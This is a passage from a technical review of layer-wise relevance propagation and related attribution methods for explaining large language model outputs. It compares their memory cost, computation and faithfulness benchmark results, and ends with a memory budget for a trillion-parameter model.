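Two changes could together shorten the 13 hours to under four. Several directions can share one forward pass if there is memory for their derivatives, and in a model that processes text from left to right, the derivatives at all positions before the chosen token are zero and can be skipped. The computation would still take hundreds of times longer than a backward pass with checkpointing. The 100 random passes take about 70 times as long as that backward pass, save 3 GB and give only an estimate.

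Comparisons in training have given the same result. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, criticise earlier work for comparing forward-only methods with backpropagation that stores every intermediate value. They fine-tuned language models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that backpropagation with checkpointing reached up to 31.1 percent higher accuracy with up to 3.8 times less computation, at comparable memory. The forward-only estimators had to cover many more dimensions than a prompt has tokens, but training can average out noise over thousands of steps, while an explanation of one output has to be accurate by itself.

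Shukla and Shin identify when forward mode is worth using. Its memory advantage grows with the length of the computation and its error grows with the number of inputs, so it works best for long computations with few inputs. When they recovered a handful of coefficients from long simulations of differential equations, forward mode needed 10 to 1,000 times less memory than backpropagation with checkpointing, though it was generally no faster. A transformer with 80 layers and 4,096 tokens has far more inputs relative to the length of its computation. Grouping the tokens into a few large parts, such as the question and each of three documents, reduces the number of inputs. Four exact forward-mode passes would then be enough, and would take about as much compute as eight ordinary forward passes.

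Forward-mode passes are more promising for explaining many outputs at once, because each pass gives the derivative of every output along its direction, while a backward pass explains only one output. Exact LRP needs 4,096 backward passes to explain the model's prediction at each of 4,096 positions. The same 100 random sign patterns would estimate all of those explanations together, each with the error derived above. That error could be acceptable in a survey of which tokens matter most across a long text.

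### AtMan

Another way to avoid the backward pass is to change something in the model and observe the output. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) does this inside the attention layers. For each token in turn, it multiplies all attention scores directed at that token by 0.1, in every layer and head, before the softmax. It then measures how much the cross-entropy of the target text rises, that is, how much less probable the text becomes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries", suppressing "burgers" had by far the largest effect. In images, where many patches carry the same information, the method suppresses similar patches together. By the formula, multiplying by 0.1 reduces attention to a token only where its score is positive, because a negative score moves up towards zero and gives the token more attention.

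AtMan measures the effect of an intervention, as leave-one-out does, and does not approximate LRP. More passes would not bring its scores closer to relevance, and the scores need not sum to the output. You and colleagues note that relevance and leave-one-out scores are the same in a purely linear network. A single ReLU is enough to make them differ, as the small network showed.

When it appeared, AtMan compared well with gradient-based methods. On questions about short passages, with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it found the annotated answer with a mean average precision of 73.7 percent. Gradient times input reached 51.7 percent, and a method by Chefer and colleagues that combines gradients with LRP in the attention layers reached 72.7 percent. On images, AtMan scored 65.5 percent and the next best method 60.5 percent. Its score fell slightly with larger models, to 63.6 percent at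 30 billion parameters.

On an 80 GB A100, AtMan used about as much memory as a plain forward pass. Chefer and colleagues' method used more than twice as much and ran out of memory on larger models or longer inputs. AtMan was slower, however. It took 1 to 3 seconds to explain an image of 144 tokens, about ten times as long as the gradient method, even with 16 perturbed copies in each batch. Deiseroth and colleagues' claim that AtMan adds almost no overhead is therefore true only of memory. AtMan needs one forward pass per token, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens would need 4,096 passes unless the user groups tokens into larger chunks.

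In the same test, the gradient method did not fit into 80 GB for a model with 34 billion parameters, despite some memory optimisations. Exact LRP should fit, because the weights take 68 GB at 2 bytes per number, which leaves 12 GB. The prompts averaged 165 tokens, and at that length even a 70-billion-parameter model would need only about 5 GB to store all its activations and attention matrices. The failure was therefore probably due to that particular program rather than a limit of backward methods. AtMan had led in accuracy, but according to Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP gave the best results in a later evaluation that included AtMan.

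## What has been measured on large models

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and reported more faithful attributions than those from gradient, attention and perturbation methods. In Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of several feed-forward blocks, so relevance must also pass through the routing. AttnLRP's backward pass also gives the relevance of hidden units, whereas a perturbation method needs separate runs for each layer. In one example, they used these scores to find a neuron behind the answer "Arctic". Switching it off and activating other neurons changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

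### Model sizes and known failures

Later work has used larger models and longer inputs, but not both at once.

| Model | Parameters | Method | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active per token | R-lens, which uses some LRP rules | Short test prompts |
| LLaMA 2-70B | 70 billion | AttnLRP | Four A100 GPUs with 160 GB in total, out of memory before 4,096 tokens |
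| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | AttnLRP | 4-bit weights, about 30 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Layer-wise Target Propagation | A100 GPUs with 40 GB each, short factual prompts |
| Several models | Under 8 billion | LRP attribution graphs | Agent prompts averaging 12,374 tokens |

The DeepSeek run appears to be the largest, but it uses ordinary gradients in the attention layers and does not score input tokens. The largest model in the table with token relevance scores is LLaMA 2-70B.

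LRP can run on a model without producing sensible scores. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported, but marks Qwen 3 as experimental because its attributions are skewed toward the first token. It doesn't explain the skew, but part of the reason may be that many language models direct a lot of attention to the first token regardless of what it is. A sampling method would reproduce this skew, and one that follows random paths would spend most of its walks on a token of no interest. For GPT-2, LXT recommends contrastive explanations, which attribute the difference between two logits.

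### How researchers test faithfulness

Many of the faithfulness results above come from deletion tests, which remove tokens in order of relevance, or insertion tests, which add them to an empty prompt in that order. Both tests give the model text with missing words, which it rarely saw in training, so the output may change because the text is unusual rather than because the missing words mattered.

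Soft tests try to avoid this by keeping each token with probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and setting the other tokens' embeddings to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that when a soft test measures how well the kept tokens preserve the output, it favours methods with high average scores. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives the squares of these numbers. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 2 tokens on average and the second only 1.26, so the first will probably look better.

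Their correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

In the example, this makes the two methods identical. LRP first needs an extra step that maps relevance to the range from 0 to 1, because relevance can be negative. The result depends on that mapping.

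Huang and Chan also distinguish between tests that let the model recompute its attention after tokens are removed and tests that keep the original attention weights fixed. CP-LRP's rules treat attention weights as fixed, so the second kind of test may favour it over AttnLRP. In experiments on Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own gradient method did well when important words were removed, but no method dominated when they were kept.

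Circuit benchmarks test scores for internal components instead of tokens. A circuit is a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough for a task. The test keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores and replaces the activations of all others with those from a second prompt that has a different answer. Let $d_k$ be the resulting difference between the logits of the right answer and the second prompt's answer, $d_0$ the difference with every component replaced, and $d_{\text{all}}$ the difference in the intact model. Faithfulness is then

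$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{d_k - d_0}{d_{\text{all}} - d_0} .$$

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark averages faithfulness over examples, plots it against the fraction of components kept, and uses the area under the curve, called CPR, as the main score. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies two flaws in this score. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can hide failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the area. The step between keeping 50 percent and 100 percent of the components takes up half the curve's width, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 from that step alone. The paper therefore adds a second measure, compactness, which is based on how often the reduced model still prefers the right answer, with more weight given to small circuits.

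### AttnLRP on the circuit benchmark

Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random number $k$, turns the scores into a soft mask whose entries add up to $k$, and uses the mask to mix each component's activation with the one from the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because $k$ varies, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size.

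Arora and colleagues tested it on 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks included arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. AttnLRP did worse on all 12, by an average CPR of 0.74 on the test set. The table gives averages on the validation set.

| Method | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100 to 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
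| RelP | 100 to 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 100 to 1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Matryoshka attribution has a large lead in CPR but a small one in compactness. A CPR of 2.06 means the reduced models' logit difference was on average about twice that of the intact model. Matryoshka attribution trains on this difference, so it learns to leave out components that work against the right answer, which raises CPR. It also produces one ranking for a whole task from many pairs of prompts, so it is not a substitute for AttnLRP when debugging one wrong answer. AttnLRP can explain a single output without a second prompt.

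Among methods that need no training, AttnLRP matched Integrated Gradients in CPR with a tenth of the backward passes. It also did better than replacing components one at a time and measuring the effect, which took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task. The better of two versions of that method trailed Matryoshka attribution by 0.92. When Arora and colleagues scored individual feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, AttnLRP was the best or joint best gradient-based method on every task, but its CPR ranged from 1.2 to 2.1, against 4.4 to 8.2 for Matryoshka attribution.

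The benchmark also separates the effects of attention gradients and equal splits, which the leave-one-out study of AttnLRP and CP-LRP could not. RelP (relevance patching) treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. Letting ordinary gradients through the attention weights raised its CPR from 0.72 to 0.85, and adding AttnLRP's equal splits raised it further to 1.32. Replacing AttnLRP's softmax rule with one that conserves relevance lowered the score to 0.56, which supports Achtibat and colleagues' decision to give up conservation at that step. Another variant, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass because the softmax gradient can nearly vanish. It scored 1.31, no better than AttnLRP. These results concern components in short, artificial tasks, so they don't contradict the finding that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on film reviews.

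### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Layer-wise Target Propagation, the backward method whose memory use was compared earlier with that of activation patching. The method propagates the output token's direction back to the input, then scores each input token by the inner product of its embedding and the propagated direction. Where the model multiplies activations, adjustable weights determine how much is propagated to each factor.

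The experiments do not include AttnLRP as a baseline, so they do not show that this method beats it. At the default settings, the two methods appear to be the same. Both give half of the weight to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, and both split the weight equally between the two branches of the feed-forward block. They also treat activation functions and normalisation the same way, and Jantsch and colleagues take the softmax rule from AttnLRP. The results are therefore useful evidence about AttnLRP.

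They measured how much of the correct token's probability remained after removing the highest-scoring tokens, and how much returned when they kept only those. The total score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. On Llama 3.1 8B, the totals were:

| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
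| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Unmodified gradient times input was barely better than chance on two of the three datasets, so LRP's changes to the gradient matter a lot. LRP's advantage was largest on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. On questions about a passage, averaging the attention weights did almost as well as LRP and needs no backward pass. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, averaging would require only the last row of each attention matrix, about 42 MB for the whole model.

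On Qwen2.5-32B, the method scored 31.03 on factual sentences, and the next best scored 21.55. On Llama 2 7B, it scored lower than mean attention on film reviews (26.32 against 31.85). On Qwen3-4B, it scored lower on factual sentences than a method that splits the forward pass into contributions (15.83 against 20.50). Qwen 3 is also the family for which LXT reports the skew toward the first token, but the experiment does not show whether the skew caused the lower score.

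The equal split mattered much more for components than for tokens. For tokens in film reviews, no other split within the feed-forward blocks raised the total by more than 2 percent. For components in a task of completing sentences with the right name, giving 90 percent to the gate, the branch with the activation function, raised the total from 88 to 153. A program could therefore estimate AttnLRP's relevances perfectly and still produce a less useful ranking than exact LRP with a different split.

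### Uses that need many explanations

Relevance patching was developed to find circuits quickly. It estimates the effect of swapping a component's activation between two prompts by multiplying the difference in activation by the modified gradient, which avoids rerunning the model for each swap. One backward pass covers all components for one pair of prompts, but a task needs hundreds of pairs.

The R-lens, introduced in 2026, uses LRP rules to translate a model's hidden vectors into words. It builds on the J-lens, which averages over many texts the derivative of the final layer's vector with respect to a hidden vector. This average is a matrix that maps a hidden vector to a ranked list of output tokens. The R-lens holds the divisor in normalisation layers constant and changes the derivatives in feed-forward blocks as AttnLRP does, but it keeps ordinary gradients in attention. In mixture-of-experts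 models, it also treats the routing weights as constants.

The tests checked whether the top ten tokens included an unstated concept, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on all but the smallest models, and its lead grew with model size. It was most useful in early layers. For the token "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens never placed "Italy" in the top 1,000. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, so the R-lens directions also tend to have more effect on the model's answers.

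Random estimation could suit the R-lens better than it suits explanations of single outputs, because the R-lens averages over many texts and much of the random error would cancel. Computing the matrix $J$ directly for one text takes a backward pass for every coordinate of the final vector, which means thousands of passes. A program could instead draw a vector $s$ of random signs, run one backward pass to get $s^\top J$, and multiply by $s$ to get $ss^\top J$. As with the random signs for tokens, the result is correct on average. This is a derivation, not a reported experiment, and the method saves time but not memory.

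Biology studies apply LRP to small models but compute many explanations. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used LRP to check two families of models trained on gene activity in individual cells. Cell2Sentence adapts language models of up to 2 billion parameters and represents a cell as a list of its 200 or 1,000 most active genes, in descending order of activity. scGPT takes up to 1,200 genes with their activity levels. They trained a simple classifier on each model's final layer to recognise cell types, then used LRP to score how much each gene contributed to each prediction.

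The scores identified known marker genes far better than activity levels did. For subtypes of blood cells, they matched the markers better when the prediction was correct, so a poor match could be a sign that the prediction is wrong. The scores were also concentrated on the first genes in the list, most strongly in the largest Cell2Sentence model. This could be a position effect like the one in Qwen 3, or it could be because the first genes are the most active. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that the pattern does not distinguish between these explanations.

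They also tested whether two marker genes alone can distinguish closely related subtypes that share them. The markers' relevance was close to zero without interactions with other genes. With those interactions included, it was much more spread out and often favoured one subtype. A score for each gene alone would not have shown this dependence on other genes.

A second experiment used simulated cells with 128 genes and known regulatory links between them. The researchers turned genes up or down one at a time and used LRP to measure how much the altered gene contributed to the predicted activity of every gene. This gives $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ pairs for each of two cell types, and each pair needs its own backward pass. If the rules can be written as a modified gradient, one forward-mode pass along the altered gene's input would give its exact relevance for all 128 outputs. This would reduce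 the number of passes from 16,384 to 128 for each cell type and set of input cells. This is one of the few cases where a forward-only method should clearly beat a checkpointed backward pass, because only a few inputs are of interest.

### What a fair test of an approximation should report

An approximation of LRP has to be compared with exact LRP on a model where both run. Llama 3.1 8B is a reasonable choice because exact LRP fits on one 40 GB GPU for prompts of moderate length. The exact implementation should use checkpointing and blockwise attention, which save memory without approximation, so that their savings are not attributed to the approximation.

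Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B with the effects measured by activation patching. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all heads but 0.905 among the heads that had a real effect, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads. Most heads have almost no effect, so their order is largely noise. A test of token relevance should therefore report the size of the errors and the overlap among the highest-scoring tokens, as well as a correlation over all tokens.

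Checking the sum of the scores is a poor substitute for this comparison, because exact LRP may not conserve relevance either. On 200 factual sentences, Jantsch and colleagues found a normalised gap of 0.73 between the target logit and the sum of their token scores, where zero would mean perfect conservation. The gap for gradient times input was 1.01.

A test of faithfulness is still necessary, because an approximation can agree closely with a poor rule. The exact and approximate scores should go through the same test. If the approximate scores do better, that is a reason to examine the rule, but it doesn't show that the approximation is accurate.

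Peak memory should be reported with and without the weights, together with the number format, prompt length and batch size. Runtime should include any search for candidates and any exact checks afterwards.

A test should plot the error against the number of samples over several independent runs. If the error levels off, the method is biased, for example because it samples a denominator. The test should also cover models of different depths, because the error of path sampling with signed shares can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and this would not show up in a small model.

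None of the work discussed so far reports all of this for a sampled approximation of LRP. Jantsch and colleagues report faithfulness, runtime, peak memory and agreement with activation patching, but their method involves no sampling and they do not compare it with exact LRP. DynamicLRP's tests cover faithfulness, memory and runtime, but the method computes its rules exactly. Binder and colleagues measured sampling error, but only for averages of complete LRP heatmaps.

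### A budget for a trillion parameters

At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB. Holding the weights requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each, before LRP starts. With 4-bit weights, seven would be enough, but LRP would then explain the rounded model.

The rest of the budget depends on the architecture. Suppose the model is a mixture of experts with 60 layers and a width of 8,192. In each layer, every token passes through 8 of about 330 experts, each with an inner width of 2,048, so the model uses about 40 billion weights per token. Each activation takes 2 bytes, attention runs in blocks, and the program stores one hidden state per layer and recomputes the other activations.

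| Item | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Checkpoints | 4 GB | 129 GB |
| Activations of the layer being processed | 2 GB | 69 GB |
| Total | 1,006 GB | 1,198 GB |

For the shorter prompt, the explanation needs less than 1 percent as much memory as the weights. The 13 GPUs have 40 GB to spare, enough for about 26,000 tokens if the software needed no extra memory. The longer prompt would need two or three more GPUs. At 100 trillion operations per second, explaining the shorter prompt takes about 10 seconds of computation. If the layers are spread over the GPUs, the GPUs work one after another, so a single explanation is no faster with 13 GPUs than with one. The GPUs can still process several prompts at the same time.

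As in the 70-billion-parameter example, sampling relevance would save little memory. Replacing the relevance vectors with random walkers would save at most about 0.2 GB of the 1,000 GB, or 0.02 percent. It would not let the program skip many experts either. The 4,096 tokens are routed to experts 32,768 times in each layer, about 100 times per expert, so the forward pass needs nearly all the weights.

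Offloading is more effective. Two layers of weights take 33 GB, so one 80 GB GPU could process the shorter prompt if the computer had a little over 1 TB of main memory. The weights would have to be copied twice, which is about 2 TB and takes 80 seconds at 25 GB per second. Exact LRP on a trillion-parameter model should be possible on one GPU in about a minute and a half. This is a calculation, and the software would need to support that architecture.

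Outsiders can run LRP only on models whose weights are public, because it needs the weights and internal activations, and a company that offers its model only through an interface provides neither. Users can still remove parts of the prompt and observe how the answer changes, or how its probability changes if the interface returns probabilities. The company could run LRP itself and publish the results, but nobody outside could check them. Even when the weights are public, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, according to LXT.
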